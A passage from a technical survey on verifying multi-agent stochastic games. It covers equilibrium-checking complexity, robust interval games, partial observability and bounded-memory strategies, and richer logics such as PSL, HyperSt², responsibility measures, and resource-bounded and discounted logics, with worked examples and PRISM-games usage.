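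They prove that checking a given set of strategies for subgame perfection takes only polynomial memory, while checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it requires exponential time in the worst case. This is surprising because subgame perfection is the stricter condition. The result also means that checking for a Nash equilibrium can be as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch.

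A failure of subgame perfection is easier to find than a failure of Nash equilibrium. If strategies are not subgame perfect, then after some history an agent can gain immediately by making one small change. An algorithm can guess that history and compare the agent's probability of success with and without the change. A Nash equilibrium only has to hold from the start, where a profitable deviation may need many changes that help only in combination, so the algorithm has to work out a best response step by step.

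Both results cover very compact inputs. The number of steps is written in binary, so a few digits can describe a very long game, and the sizes of the agents' memories multiply when the algorithm combines them. If the deadline is short and the strategies need little memory, solving one Markov decision process per agent may still be quick.

Their test is exact, so it can reject an equilibrium whose probabilities have been rounded. Every probability in a strategy must have a fixed number of binary digits, so the stag hunt's randomised equilibrium, with probabilities such as 1/3 and 4/9, has no exact representation. If the coalition sends both members with probability 0.333 instead of 1/3, player 1 expects 1.998 from cooperating and 2 from acting alone. Cooperating with probability 4/9 is then no longer a best response, and an exact test rejects the strategies even though player 1 could gain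 less than 0.001 by deviating. When strategies come from numerical software, an analyst will usually want to know the largest gain any agent could make by deviating, and then decide whether it is small enough to ignore.

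## Allowing for uncertain probabilities, partial sight and limited memory

The calculations so far assume that the modeller knows every probability exactly and that every agent sees the whole state. In practice, an engineer may know only that a radio link works between 60% and 80% of the time, and a robot may be unable to tell two rooms apart. Model checkers can allow for uncertain probabilities with moderately more computation. Partial sight is much harder, and in general no algorithm can handle it unless the modeller limits the agents' memory.

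### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Suppose an agent has two ways to do a job, and the engineer knows only a range for each one's probability of success:

| | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Action B | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.7 |

In a model built from the midpoints, A is the better choice and succeeds with probability 0.7. But A guarantees only 0.6, while B guarantees 0.65. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.68, the midpoint model satisfies it, although neither action can guarantee it. However, if A's true probability is 0.8, choosing B instead lowers the agent's probability of success by at least 0.1.

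He and Parker extend this worst-case reasoning to concurrent games. In an interval game, each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. A fictional player called *nature* picks the actual probabilities, which must lie within their intervals and add up to 1. The robust value of a state is

sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of inf over P of Pr(ψ),

where P ranges over everything nature may pick. For rewards, the expected total replaces Pr(ψ).

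Nature and the coalition's opponents both minimise the coalition's result, so they can be treated as one player. This turns the interval game into an ordinary two-player game with an extra state after each joint action, where the merged opponent chooses the probabilities. The merged opponent needs to consider only the corners of the set of permitted distributions, but there can be very many. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, an action with 21 possible successors, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, has almost 3.9 million corners.

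He and Parker's algorithm therefore never builds the extra states. In each round of value iteration, it finds the worst distribution for each joint action directly:

1. Give every successor its lowest permitted probability.
2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the successor that has the lowest current value and filling each one up to its upper bound.

Suppose an action leads to success (value 1) with a probability in [0.5, 0.7], to a second chance (value 0.4) in [0.1, 0.4], and to failure (value 0) in [0.1, 0.3]. The lower bounds sum to 0.7. In the worst case, as much of the remaining 0.3 as possible goes to failure, which can receive only 0.2 more, and the other 0.1 goes to the second chance. The expected value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.58.

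These worst-case numbers become the entries of the matrix game for the state, which the model checker solves as before. In the earlier example of a sender and a jammer, channel A worked with probability 0.9 when the jammer blocked B. If the engineer knows only that this probability is between 0.7 and 0.95, the entry becomes 0.7 and the value of the game falls from 0.48 to 0.45. The jammer now has less reason to block A, so the sender should use A more often, with probability 0.375 instead of 0.3, even though A is now assumed to be less reliable.

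With a deadline, nature's worst-case choice of probabilities can depend on how many steps remain. Suppose an action leads to state s or state t, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. From s, the next step reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. From t, the goal is exactly two steps away. If one step remains after the action, the goal cannot be reached from t in time, so the worst case gives t probability 0.6. If two steps remain, t is certain to lead to the goal in time, so the worst case gives s probability 0.6.

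### What the intervals assume

He and Parker assume that nature chooses probabilities independently for each state and joint action. If the real uncertainties have a common cause, the result is too pessimistic. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example using the river shared by two companies. When only one company treats its wastewater, normal water becomes high quality with probability 0.5 + x, and high-quality water stays that way with probability 0.75 − x, where x is the same unknown in both, between 0 and 0.25. One company acting alone can guarantee that normal water will be high quality two steps later with probability at least 0.375, since (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) never falls below that. With two independent intervals, nature could set both probabilities to 0.5, and the guarantee would fall to 0.25.

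When probabilities are linked, it can also matter whether a single strategy has to work for all their permitted values. The paper's stated aim is to find strategies that withstand all perturbations, but its formal definition only requires the formula to be true in each permitted model, which allows a different strategy in each. Suppose one action succeeds with probability x and another with probability 1 − x, where x is between 0.2 and 0.8. In every model, at least one of the actions succeeds with probability 0.5 or more. But an agent that doesn't know x can guarantee 0.5 only by tossing a fair coin to choose between them. If it sticks to one action, it can guarantee only 0.2. For independent intervals, He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature fixes its probabilities before or after the players choose.

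They also require each transition either to be impossible or to have a lower bound above zero, so nature can make a possible transition unlikely but can't rule it out. Suppose an agent can retry a task forever, and each attempt succeeds with a probability in [0.001, 0.1]. The agent will eventually succeed with probability 1. If the interval is [0, 0.1], nature can pick 0, and the guaranteed probability is 0. A deadline makes the result less sensitive to whether the lower bound is 0.001 or 0. With 100 attempts, the guaranteed probabilities are about 0.095 and 0.

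Bahmani and colleagues call single-agent interval models *stable* if they meet this condition. For goals that combine temporal operators freely, the same automata work for stable models as for ordinary Markov decision processes. When an interval includes zero, nature can remove transitions, and the analyst needs a more restrictive automaton whose choices remain correct against an adversary.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* also considers a looser kind of error, in which every probability may be off by up to ε, including those the modeller set to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.05, one company alone can guarantee high-quality water in the next step with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5, so the formula ⟨⟨company1⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [X high] is no longer true. Both companies together can guarantee it with probability 0.95 instead of 1.

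### Equilibria that survive the uncertainty

When two coalitions have separate goals, He and Parker make nature a third player, because it can't simply join one side. They have nature minimise the sum of the two coalitions' results, and define a *robust Nash equilibrium* as a pair of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium whatever probabilities nature picks.

An equilibrium of the three-player game may not be robust in this sense, because nature minimises the sum and ignores how each side's incentives change. One of their examples has these payoffs, where p is between 0.2 and 0.4:

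| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both players choose B, their payoffs add up to 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2. The players then get 0.4 and 0.8, and neither gains by switching to A. But if p is 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 from B and would get 0.7 by switching to A. The algorithm therefore tests each candidate by computing the most that either side could gain by deviating under any permitted probabilities. It rejects (B, B) and keeps (A, A), where neither player ever gains by deviating.

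Sometimes no robust equilibrium exists. The agent that chose between A, with a success probability in [0.6, 0.8], and B, with one in [0.65, 0.7], has no such strategy. If it uses A, it would prefer B when the true values are 0.6 and 0.7, and if it uses B, it would prefer A when they are 0.8 and 0.65. Choosing randomly between the two reduces the possible regret but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that uses A with probability 0.6 could never gain more than 0.06 by switching, so it has an approximate robust equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.06.

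He and Parker state that robust equilibria and robust optimal strategies coincide when the two sides have opposite goals. This example looks like an exception under their own definition. Against an opponent who wants the agent to fail, B is the robust optimal choice, but the agent would gain by switching if A turned out to be better. The worst-case values don't depend on their claim. When the search for a robust equilibrium fails, an analyst can narrow the intervals, accept a larger ε or use the worst-case guarantee instead.

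### The cost of robustness

He and Parker added interval games with two players or coalitions to PRISM-games and tested them on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. They widened every probability other than 0 and 1 in existing concurrent models into an interval. For worst-case formulas, the interval version took at most twice as long as the original, and they checked models with over 2 million states and 10 million transitions within two hours. In one ALOHA model, the interval version was faster than the original because value iteration needed fewer rounds.

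Equilibrium formulas cost far more:

| Model | States | Time, exact | Time, intervals | Sum, exact | Sum, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 4 × 4 grid | 226 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Robots, 8 × 8 grid | 3,970 | 1.03 s | 54.7 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid | 20,450 | 8.55 s | 2,896 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| ALOHA with a deadline | 413,035 | 3.96 s | 3,306 s | 1.97 | 1.97 |

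In the robot models, an error of 0.01 in each probability lowers the sum by 3% on the smallest grid and by 18% on the largest, where robots take more steps and more errors can accumulate. If a modeller rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the final result may therefore be less certain than the rounding suggests.

The same method can compute an optimistic value by assuming that nature helps the coalition. The two values give a range that contains the true value, as long as the true probabilities lie in their intervals. If the range is narrow, better estimates of the probabilities would make little difference to the result.

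### When agents cannot tell states apart

Suppose a robot starts in one of two equally dark rooms, west or east of the room with its charger, each with probability 1/2. If it moves towards the charger, it gets there, and if it moves the other way, it hits a wall and stays put. The model's first step places the robot in one of the dark rooms, so a deadline of two steps leaves time for one move.

Under the standard semantics, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [F≤2 charger] is true. The definition lets the strategy depend on the state, so the robot goes east from the west room and west from the east room. But a robot that can't tell the rooms apart succeeds with probability only 0.5. Its prospects with more time depend on what it can remember and whether it can randomise:

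| Robot's strategy | One move | Two moves | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always moves in the same direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a fair coin before each move | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Tries east first, then west | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

To model partial sight, *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* gives each agent an observation function, which maps each state to what the agent observes there. An *observation-based* strategy must respond the same way to any two histories that produce the same sequence of observations. Both dark rooms produce the observation "dark", so the robot's first move must be the same in each.

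Each member of a coalition relies on its own observations, whereas the usual coalition game merges the members into one player that knows everything they know. Suppose agent 1 can see which part of a machine is broken, but only agent 2 can repair it. The merged player repairs the right part at once, while separate agents need some way to communicate. A modeller should include their messages as actions, with any delay or chance of loss.

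Observation-based strategies don't remove every overstatement. In the paper's semantics, a coalition formula is true in a state if some strategy works from that actual state, even if the agent doesn't know that it is there. In the west room, "always go east" reaches the charger in one move, and in the east room "always go west" does. So ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [X charger] is true in both rooms, and the nested formula

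⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [X ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [X charger]]

is true at the start, although the robot has only an even chance of arriving in time. Under partial sight, it is safer to write the whole task inside one coalition operator.

### Why unlimited memory is a problem

If agents have partial sight and can remember everything they have observed, checking PATL is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. This is already true of ATL, which has no probabilities. Alur and colleagues announced the ATL result, relying on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) gave a formal proof.

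The proof builds games that simulate Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of computers. Agents must act the same way after histories they cannot tell apart, and the games are built so that this constraint forces a successful coalition to reproduce the machine's computation step by step. Checking the formula would then determine whether the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. A game without chance is a special case of a stochastic game, so the result also holds for PATL, at least when coalitions use deterministic strategies.

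For the richer logic PATL\*, even one agent is enough. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) credits this result to Huang, Su and Zhang, who in 2012 studied agents that remember all their observations and can count the steps that have passed.

Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, proved that checking ATL remains undecidable for games with three or more players when strategies must use finite memory but that memory can be arbitrarily large. An algorithm could try strategies with one memory state, then two, and so on. It would eventually find a suitable strategy if one existed, but otherwise it might never stop. The modeller therefore has to limit the memory size in advance.

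### Agents with no memory

A *forgetful*, or memoryless, strategy determines an action, or a distribution over actions, from the current observation alone. It suits simple controllers that react directly to their sensors. Memoryless strategies are often optimal when players see the whole state, but under partial sight they can be much worse than strategies with memory, as the robot's chances within two moves show.

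An agent with finitely many observations has finitely many deterministic forgetful strategies. With ten observations and three actions available at each, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. As in turn-based games with full sight, a strategy that meets the coalition's threshold is a short proof that the coalition can meet it, so the problem is in NP for a formula with one coalition operator.

Nested operators make the problem harder. For ATL with forgetful strategies and partial sight, checking is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with access to a solver for NP problems. For ATL\*, checking is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time.

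Randomising can help a forgetful agent, as with the coin-tossing robot, but it makes finding a strategy harder because the probabilities can take infinitely many values. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports a result of Junges on reaching a goal with at least a given probability when memory is limited. The problem is NP-complete for deterministic strategies and as hard as the existential theory of the reals for randomised ones.

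PRISM-games has no option to restrict a player to memoryless strategies. For a small model, an analyst can instead write each candidate strategy into the model and run an ordinary query for each one. At one second per query, checking the 59,049 strategies above would take about 16 hours.

### Agents with bounded memory

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* represents an agent with limited memory as a small automaton. It has at most b memory states, and three rules that determine:

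- the first memory state, given the first observation;
- the next action, given the memory state and the current observation;
- the next memory state, given the same two things.

With b = 1 the agent is forgetful. The robot needs two memory states to try east first and then west.

Earlier work often let an agent remember its last k observations instead, which is strictly less powerful than using an automaton. Suppose an agent sees a blue or a red light, waits in a grey room for an unpredictable time, and must then press the button of the same colour. An automaton with two memory states can store the colour for as long as necessary. An agent that remembers only its last k observations has to guess whenever the wait is longer than k steps, however large k is.

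The paper's algorithm guesses an automaton for each coalition member and combines them with the game, so that only the opponents and nature have choices left. If each probability can be off by up to ε, the worst case can then be computed in polynomial time. For deterministic coalition strategies, the full problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a guess-and-check procedure can solve with the help of an NP solver. This includes exact probabilities, where ε is 0. The bound stays the same if the uncertain probabilities depend on a fixed number of shared parameters, such as the x in the river example. If the number of parameters is not fixed and strategies can be randomised, the problem is in a much higher class, based on formulas about real numbers with three alternating blocks of "there exists" and "for all".

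These are upper bounds on difficulty, and the paper leaves matching lower bounds open. It also offers no implementation. A direct search would be slow even for small controllers. With two memory states, ten observations and three actions, a controller has six options for its next action and memory state in each of 20 cases, so there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible controllers.

The algorithms don't limit the opponents' sight or memory, which makes the coalition's guarantee more conservative and keeps the check simple. If opponents had to choose deterministic forgetful strategies, finding their best reply to a fixed coalition strategy would also require a search over strategies. Deciding whether every such reply leaves the coalition with enough probability of reaching a goal would then be coNP-complete instead of solvable in polynomial time.

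### Strategies that are short enough to write down

An agent with 1,000 observations can have a forgetful strategy with 1,000 unrelated instructions, which no person could learn. *Natural strategies* limit the length of the instructions instead of the memory. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, define one as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule always applies. A delivery robot might use:

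1. If the battery is low, go to the charger.
2. If the path is blocked, turn.
3. Otherwise, go forward.

A strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions, so this one has complexity 3. In the version with memory, conditions are regular expressions, which describe patterns in the history. The robot in the dark could have one rule that sends it east after the history "start, dark" and another that sends it west after any other history.

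A short expression can describe a pattern that takes many memory states to recognise. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* notes that translating natural strategies into automata can make them exponentially larger, so its algorithms don't check natural strategies efficiently. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* studies these strategies directly in games with chance.

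Aruta and colleagues implemented a related logic in VITAMIN, an open-source model checker, and tested it on a scenario in which a drone helps a carrier escape a villain. One formula expresses that the two can reach safety before the villain gets too close, using rules of total complexity at most 2 and no more than 5 units of energy. If the limits on complexity and energy are fixed, checking memoryless natural strategies takes polynomial time, because the number of short rule lists grows only polynomially with the model. If the limits are part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. For natural strategies with memory, it is in PSPACE.

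However, their games have no random transitions. Formulas have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.7 for "at a safe distance" describes how safe the distance is, not the probability that it is safe. A result from VITAMIN doesn't determine whether a PATL formula is true.

### Turning partial sight into full sight

In some models, an analyst can remove partial observation before looking for a strategy. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, studied a network defender who can't observe everything an attacker does. They assumed that the attacker could observe everything, transformed the game into one that both sides can observe fully, and used PRISM-games to find a strategy for the defender.

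They proved that the resulting strategy also works in the original game, but only for some rPATL properties without step limits and for a subclass of games in which the defender can observe the events that trigger its defences. The transformation also made the analysis considerably faster in their experiments on a real network. The transformation doesn't work for the robot in the dark, which has to act differently in two rooms that it can't tell apart.

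### Choosing assumptions that err in the right direction

An analyst who can't model sight, memory and probabilities exactly can still choose which way the result errs. For a formula with one coalition operator, the common assumptions have these effects:

| Assumption | Bound on the coalition's real ability |
|---|---|
| The coalition sees more than it really does | upper |
| Its members share observations or random numbers that they can't really share | upper |
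| The coalition has less memory, or simpler strategies, than it really does | lower |
| The opponents see or remember more than they really do | lower |
| The opponents have fewer options than they really do | upper |
| Nature picks the worst probabilities in intervals that contain the true ones | lower |
| Nature picks the best probabilities in those intervals | upper |

Assumptions can be combined if they all raise the result or all lower it. Otherwise, the result may be too high or too low. An ordinary PRISM-games query gives both sides full sight, so when both have only partial sight, its answer isn't a reliable upper or lower bound. Using the midpoints of probability intervals has the same problem.

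An analyst can approve a system that needs a probability of at least q if the lower bound is q or more. Computing this bound means restricting the coalition to strategies it can carry out, leaving the opponents unrestricted and using worst-case probabilities. An upper bound below q is enough to reject the design. If q lies between the two bounds, giving the coalition more memory may raise the lower one. For the robot with time for two moves, the deterministic lower bound is 0.5 with one memory state and 1 with two, which matches the upper bound. The general problem is undecidable, so the bounds may not meet in other models.

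The directions are reversed for claims about what an attacker can't do. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩ P≥0.2 [F (access ∧ ¬securityCheck)], which means that attacker a has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2. If memory is limited to b states, the formula rules out only attackers within that limit, and one with more memory might still succeed. An analyst who wants to rule out every attacker should give the attacker full sight and unlimited memory, restrict the defenders to what they can really see and remember, and resolve any uncertainty about probabilities in the attacker's favour.

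## Choosing another logic when rPATL cannot state the requirement

An rPATL formula compares a probability, an expected reward or a sum of these with a fixed number. The comparison must hold either for some coalition strategy against every opposing strategy, or in an equilibrium with the best total. Some reasonable requirements don't fit this pattern, but a modeller can often express them by changing the game. This is usually worth trying first, because few of the richer logics have tools.

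### One plan that has to meet several conditions

Suppose robot 1 reaches a narrow doorway and has one chance to wait or go. If it waits, it stays outside for good. If it goes, robot 2 can either give way, which lets robot 1 through, or ram it. The designer wants a plan for robot 1 that is safe whatever robot 2 does and likely to succeed if robot 2 helps. In rPATL, the obvious attempt is

⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F crash] ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F through].

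This formula is true only because each half can use a different plan. Robot 1 satisfies the first half by waiting and the second by going.

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (2019) introduced a logic, PSL, that gives strategies names. In a slightly simplified notation, the requirement becomes

∃x (∀y P(x,y)[F crash] ≤ 0.01 ∧ ∃y P(x,y)[F through] ≥ 0.9).

- ∃x picks one strategy x, which stays the same in both halves.
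- ∀y and ∃y mean "for every strategy y" and "for some strategy y".
- P(x,y)[F crash] is the probability of a crash when robot 1 uses x and robot 2 uses y.

If robot 1 goes with probability p, robot 2 can make the probability of a crash equal to p by ramming, or the probability of success equal to p by giving way. The formula holds only if p is both at most 0.01 and at least 0.9, so it is false.

PSL also handles coalitions whose members have no shared source of randomness. Each agent has its own strategy variable, and the semantics multiplies the agents' probabilities. In the earlier game of picking sides, ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ therefore gives the correct guarantee of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

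Because strategies have names, PSL can define equilibria instead of needing a special operator for them. Let E₁(x,y) be player 1's expected payoff, which is the sum of the probability of each goal multiplied by what that goal is worth to player 1. Then x is a best response to y if

∀z (E₁(z,y) ≤ E₁(x,y)),

and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of best responses. In the stag hunt from the section on separate goals, with the coalition treated as one player, PSL can distinguish three claims:

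- Some equilibrium gives player 1 at least 5. This is true, because player 1 gets 6 when everyone cooperates.
- Every equilibrium gives player 1 at least 5. This is false, because player 1 gets 2 when nobody cooperates.
- Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least 6 against every best response to it. This is true, because if player 1 cooperates, the coalition's only best response is to send both members.

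The third claim is an example of *rational synthesis*, the search for a strategy that works against rational opponents rather than all opponents. It is useful only if the coalition knows, or correctly expects, what player 1 will do.

PSL attaches payoffs to the goals a run satisfies, not to the states it passes through, so it is poorly suited to requirements about expected energy use or completion time.

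The main drawback of PSL is that it is hard to check. If strategies can use memory, model checking is undecidable. For memoryless strategies, a checker can treat the probability of each action in each state as an unknown number and turn the whole formula into a statement about real numbers. This takes space exponential in the size of the model and triply exponential in the size of the formula. For a simpler fragment, in which a probability operator comes directly before every temporal operator, checking takes space exponential in both sizes if the nesting depth of the probability operators is fixed. The doorway formula belongs to this fragment.

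*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) adds operators for what agents can observe and gives a similar decidability result. Under partial observability, the logic is undecidable even with a single agent, but decidable for memoryless strategies.

### Comparing separate plays of the same game

PSL compares strategies from the same point in a game. A *hyperlogic* can relate several independent plays, which may start in different states. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, define what they believe to be the first one for stochastic games, called HyperSt². One of their formulas means that agent 1 has a strategy that is at least as good as all its other strategies, whatever fixed strategy agent 2 uses:

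∀s ∀s′ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ₛ ‖1‖ₛ′ ‖2‖ₛ,ₛ′ ((initₛ ∧ initₛ′) ⇒ P(F tₛ) ≥ P(F tₛ′)).

- ∀s ∀s′ sets up two plays, one starting in state s and one in s′.
- initₛ ∧ initₛ′ limits the comparison to plays that both start in the initial state.
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ₛ means that agent 1 has some strategy for the first play.
- ‖1‖ₛ′ means "for every strategy of agent 1 in the second play".
- ‖2‖ₛ,ₛ′ means "for every strategy of agent 2, used in both plays".
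- P(F tₛ) ≥ P(F tₛ′) means that the first play reaches the target t with at least as high a probability as the second.

This is stricter than optimality in rPATL. Suppose agent 1 can choose door A, which leads to the target with probability 0.5, or door B, which leads there with probability 0.9 if agent 2 then helps and 0.3 if it doesn't. In rPATL, door A is optimal because it guarantees 0.5, while door B guarantees only 0.3. But door B is better when agent 2 always helps, so no strategy is best against every opponent and the HyperSt² formula is false.

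With different starting states, the same notation can express equal treatment. For example, a formula can require that a server has one strategy under which requests from customers A and B are equally likely to succeed, whatever agent 2 does. rPATL cannot express this because it compares probabilities only with constants. A server that ignores both customers also treats them equally, so the modeller should add a minimum probability of success.

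Gerlach and colleagues show that HyperSt² contains PATL, apart from step bounds, which would be easy to add. It also covers part of rPATL's equilibrium logic. To translate ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x (P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]), they use six state variables and require a joint strategy α* with three properties:

1. The two probabilities under α* add up to at least x.
2. From every state, neither coalition can gain more than ε by deviating from α*.
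3. No other joint strategy with the second property has a higher sum.

To check for deviations, the formula compares two plays from the same state, one that follows α* and one in which a single coalition deviates. The translated formula's length grows only linearly with the original's, but the translation doesn't cover rewards or equilibrium formulas inside other coalition operators. Whether HyperSt² can express all such nested formulas is an open problem.

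Checking HyperSt² is undecidable if strategies have unlimited memory, but decidable if their memory has a fixed bound. For memoryless deterministic strategies, it takes at most exponential time and is PSPACE-hard. The basic algorithm tries every combination of states and strategies, and each probability can require a system of |S|ⁿ equations, where |S| is the number of states and n the number of state variables. In a game with 100 states, this means up to 10,000 equations for the optimality formula and up to a trillion for the translated equilibrium formula. The logic covers only turn-based games and has no reported tool.

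### Who is responsible for an outcome

After an accident, an investigator may want to know how much each agent contributed to it. rPATL can show that two cars together could have avoided a crash, but not how much each car was responsible for it.

*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) extends PATL to PATL+R by adding two kinds of causal responsibility. An agent is *actively* responsible if its actions made the outcome unavoidable for the others, although the agents could have avoided it together. An agent is *passively* responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while the others acted as they did.

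In their example, two agents can each try to catch a ball or leave it, and they collide if both try. After a collision, each agent is passively responsible because it could have left the ball. Neither is actively responsible, because the other could also have avoided the collision. PATL+R gives these responsibilities degrees. An agent's degree of passive responsibility is the probability that the outcome is avoided by that agent alone changing its action, divided by the total probability that the outcome is avoided. If each agent tries with probability 1/2, they avoid a collision with probability 3/4. Only agent 1 leaves the ball with probability 1/4, so its degree is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

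These degrees don't have to add up to a meaningful total. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore use the *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a total among players according to their average contributions. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 with probability 0.6. The calculation holds some cars to their actual strategy and lets the others do their best to avoid the crash:

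| Cars held to "don't brake" | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Holding car 1 to its strategy raises the probability of a crash by 0.48 if car 2 is still free to brake, and by 0.8 if it isn't. The average, 0.64, is car 1's degree of responsibility. Car 2's is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24. The two degrees sum to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk. If both cars had braked and still crashed, both degrees would be 0.

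Their logic, PATL-SR, can express a limit on this degree:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ D≤0.5 [bCR₁(σ, X crash)].

Here D is the degree, bCR₁ is car 1's "backward counterfactual responsibility", σ stands for the strategies the cars used, and X crash is the outcome. The formula is false because 0.64 exceeds 0.5. Unlike rPATL's P operator, D evaluates given strategies and doesn't search for good ones.

Mu and Najib also consider agents that subtract a weight λ times their degree of responsibility from their payoff. Suppose that, when the other car doesn't brake, each car's payoff is 3 higher from not braking than from braking, even with the penalty for a crash included. Braking would reduce a car's degree to 0, so car 1 prefers to brake once λ exceeds 3/0.64, or about 4.7, and car 2 once λ exceeds 3/0.24 = 12.5. The measure takes each car's abilities as given, so a car with bad brakes gets a smaller degree and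 has less reason to use them. An owner could reduce a car's degree by neglecting its brakes, unless the model includes maintenance as an earlier choice.

Both logics assume memoryless strategies and goals with a step limit, and checking them takes polynomial memory. Computing the Shapley value requires a probability for every set of agents, about a million sets for 20 agents. No tool has been reported, but an analyst can use PRISM-games instead when there are only a few agents. The table for the two cars needs four ordinary minimum-probability queries, each on a model with the relevant strategies fixed.

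### A budget that no run may exceed

A drone's plan must keep energy use within the battery's capacity on every run. But a plan can meet an rPATL limit on expected energy use, or satisfy a reward-bounded until formula, even though some of its runs exceed that capacity.

A hard budget also applies to the runs that fail. Suppose a drone has a 40-unit battery, each attempt at its task uses 10 units and succeeds with probability 0.5, and a drone that gives up needs 10 units to fly home. It can make only three attempts, because a fourth failure would leave nothing for the flight. Its probability of success is therefore 0.875. The reward-bounded formula would allow four attempts and give 0.9375, because it does not count what failed runs use afterwards. The two requirements give the same result when an agent can stop at any time without using more of the budget.

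*Resource-bounded ATL* puts such a budget into the coalition operator. Aruta and colleagues combine it with natural strategies. In symbols, their requirement for the carrier and the drone is

⟨⟨carrier, drone⟩⟩[k≤2, b≤5] (¬close U safe).

Here k limits the total complexity of the two agents' rules, b limits their energy use, and "close" means the villain is near. These games have no random transitions.

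*A Probabilistic Logic for Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) and *Probabilistic resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic* (2019) add probability to resource-bounded ATL. In PRISM-games, a modeller can get much the same effect with the variable `spent` from the section on rewards. For the drone that needs 10 units to get home, the modeller adds the condition `spent<=20` to the command for an attempt, and an ordinary query then returns 0.875.

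### Partial success and earlier success

A PATL goal is either true or false on a run, so it cannot express that a robot has nearly met its requirement when it stays 1.9 metres from people instead of 2. Fuzzy logics such as Aruta and colleagues' can express this with degrees of truth from 0 to 1. In their logic, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. "Always" takes the lowest degree along the run, so if the robot's distance is safe to degrees 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 at three successive steps, "always safe" has degree 0.7 over those steps. The value of ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G safe is the highest degree of "always safe" that the robot can guarantee.

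Degrees combine differently from probabilities. If "safe" has degree 0.7 and "charged" has degree 0.4, "safe and charged" has degree 0.4, whereas two independent events with those probabilities would both happen with probability 0.28.

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) adds degrees of satisfaction to strategy logic, the non-probabilistic logic on which PSL builds. Its formulas can name strategies and measure how well they do. In a game with chance, a modeller can instead store the lowest degree so far in a state variable and use it as the state reward. The rPATL operator I=k then gives the expected value of that reward after k steps.

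Discounted logics use degrees to express a preference for earlier success. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) studies such an extension of strategy logic. An example of the kind of formula it allows is

∃s ∀t (robot,s)(rival,t) Fᵈ delivered.

The pair (robot,s) makes the robot follow strategy s, and (rival,t) makes the rival follow t. Fᵈ is a discounted "eventually", whose value is d(i) if the first delivery happens at step i. ∃ takes the maximum over the robot's strategies, and ∀ takes the minimum over the rival's. Suppose d(i) = 0.9ⁱ, and the robot can deliver at step 5, or at step 8 if the rival blocks a shortcut. The value is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

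Checking this logic with memoryless agents is PSPACE-complete, provided the discount function is computable in polynomial space. For games with chance, the earlier construction for discounted rewards also works for goals. With this construction and a discount factor of 0.9, Pmax=? [F delivered] returns the expected discounted value. A plan that is certain to deliver at step 5 scores 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while a plan that delivers at step 2 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never delivers, scores 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405.

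### Deadlines in real time

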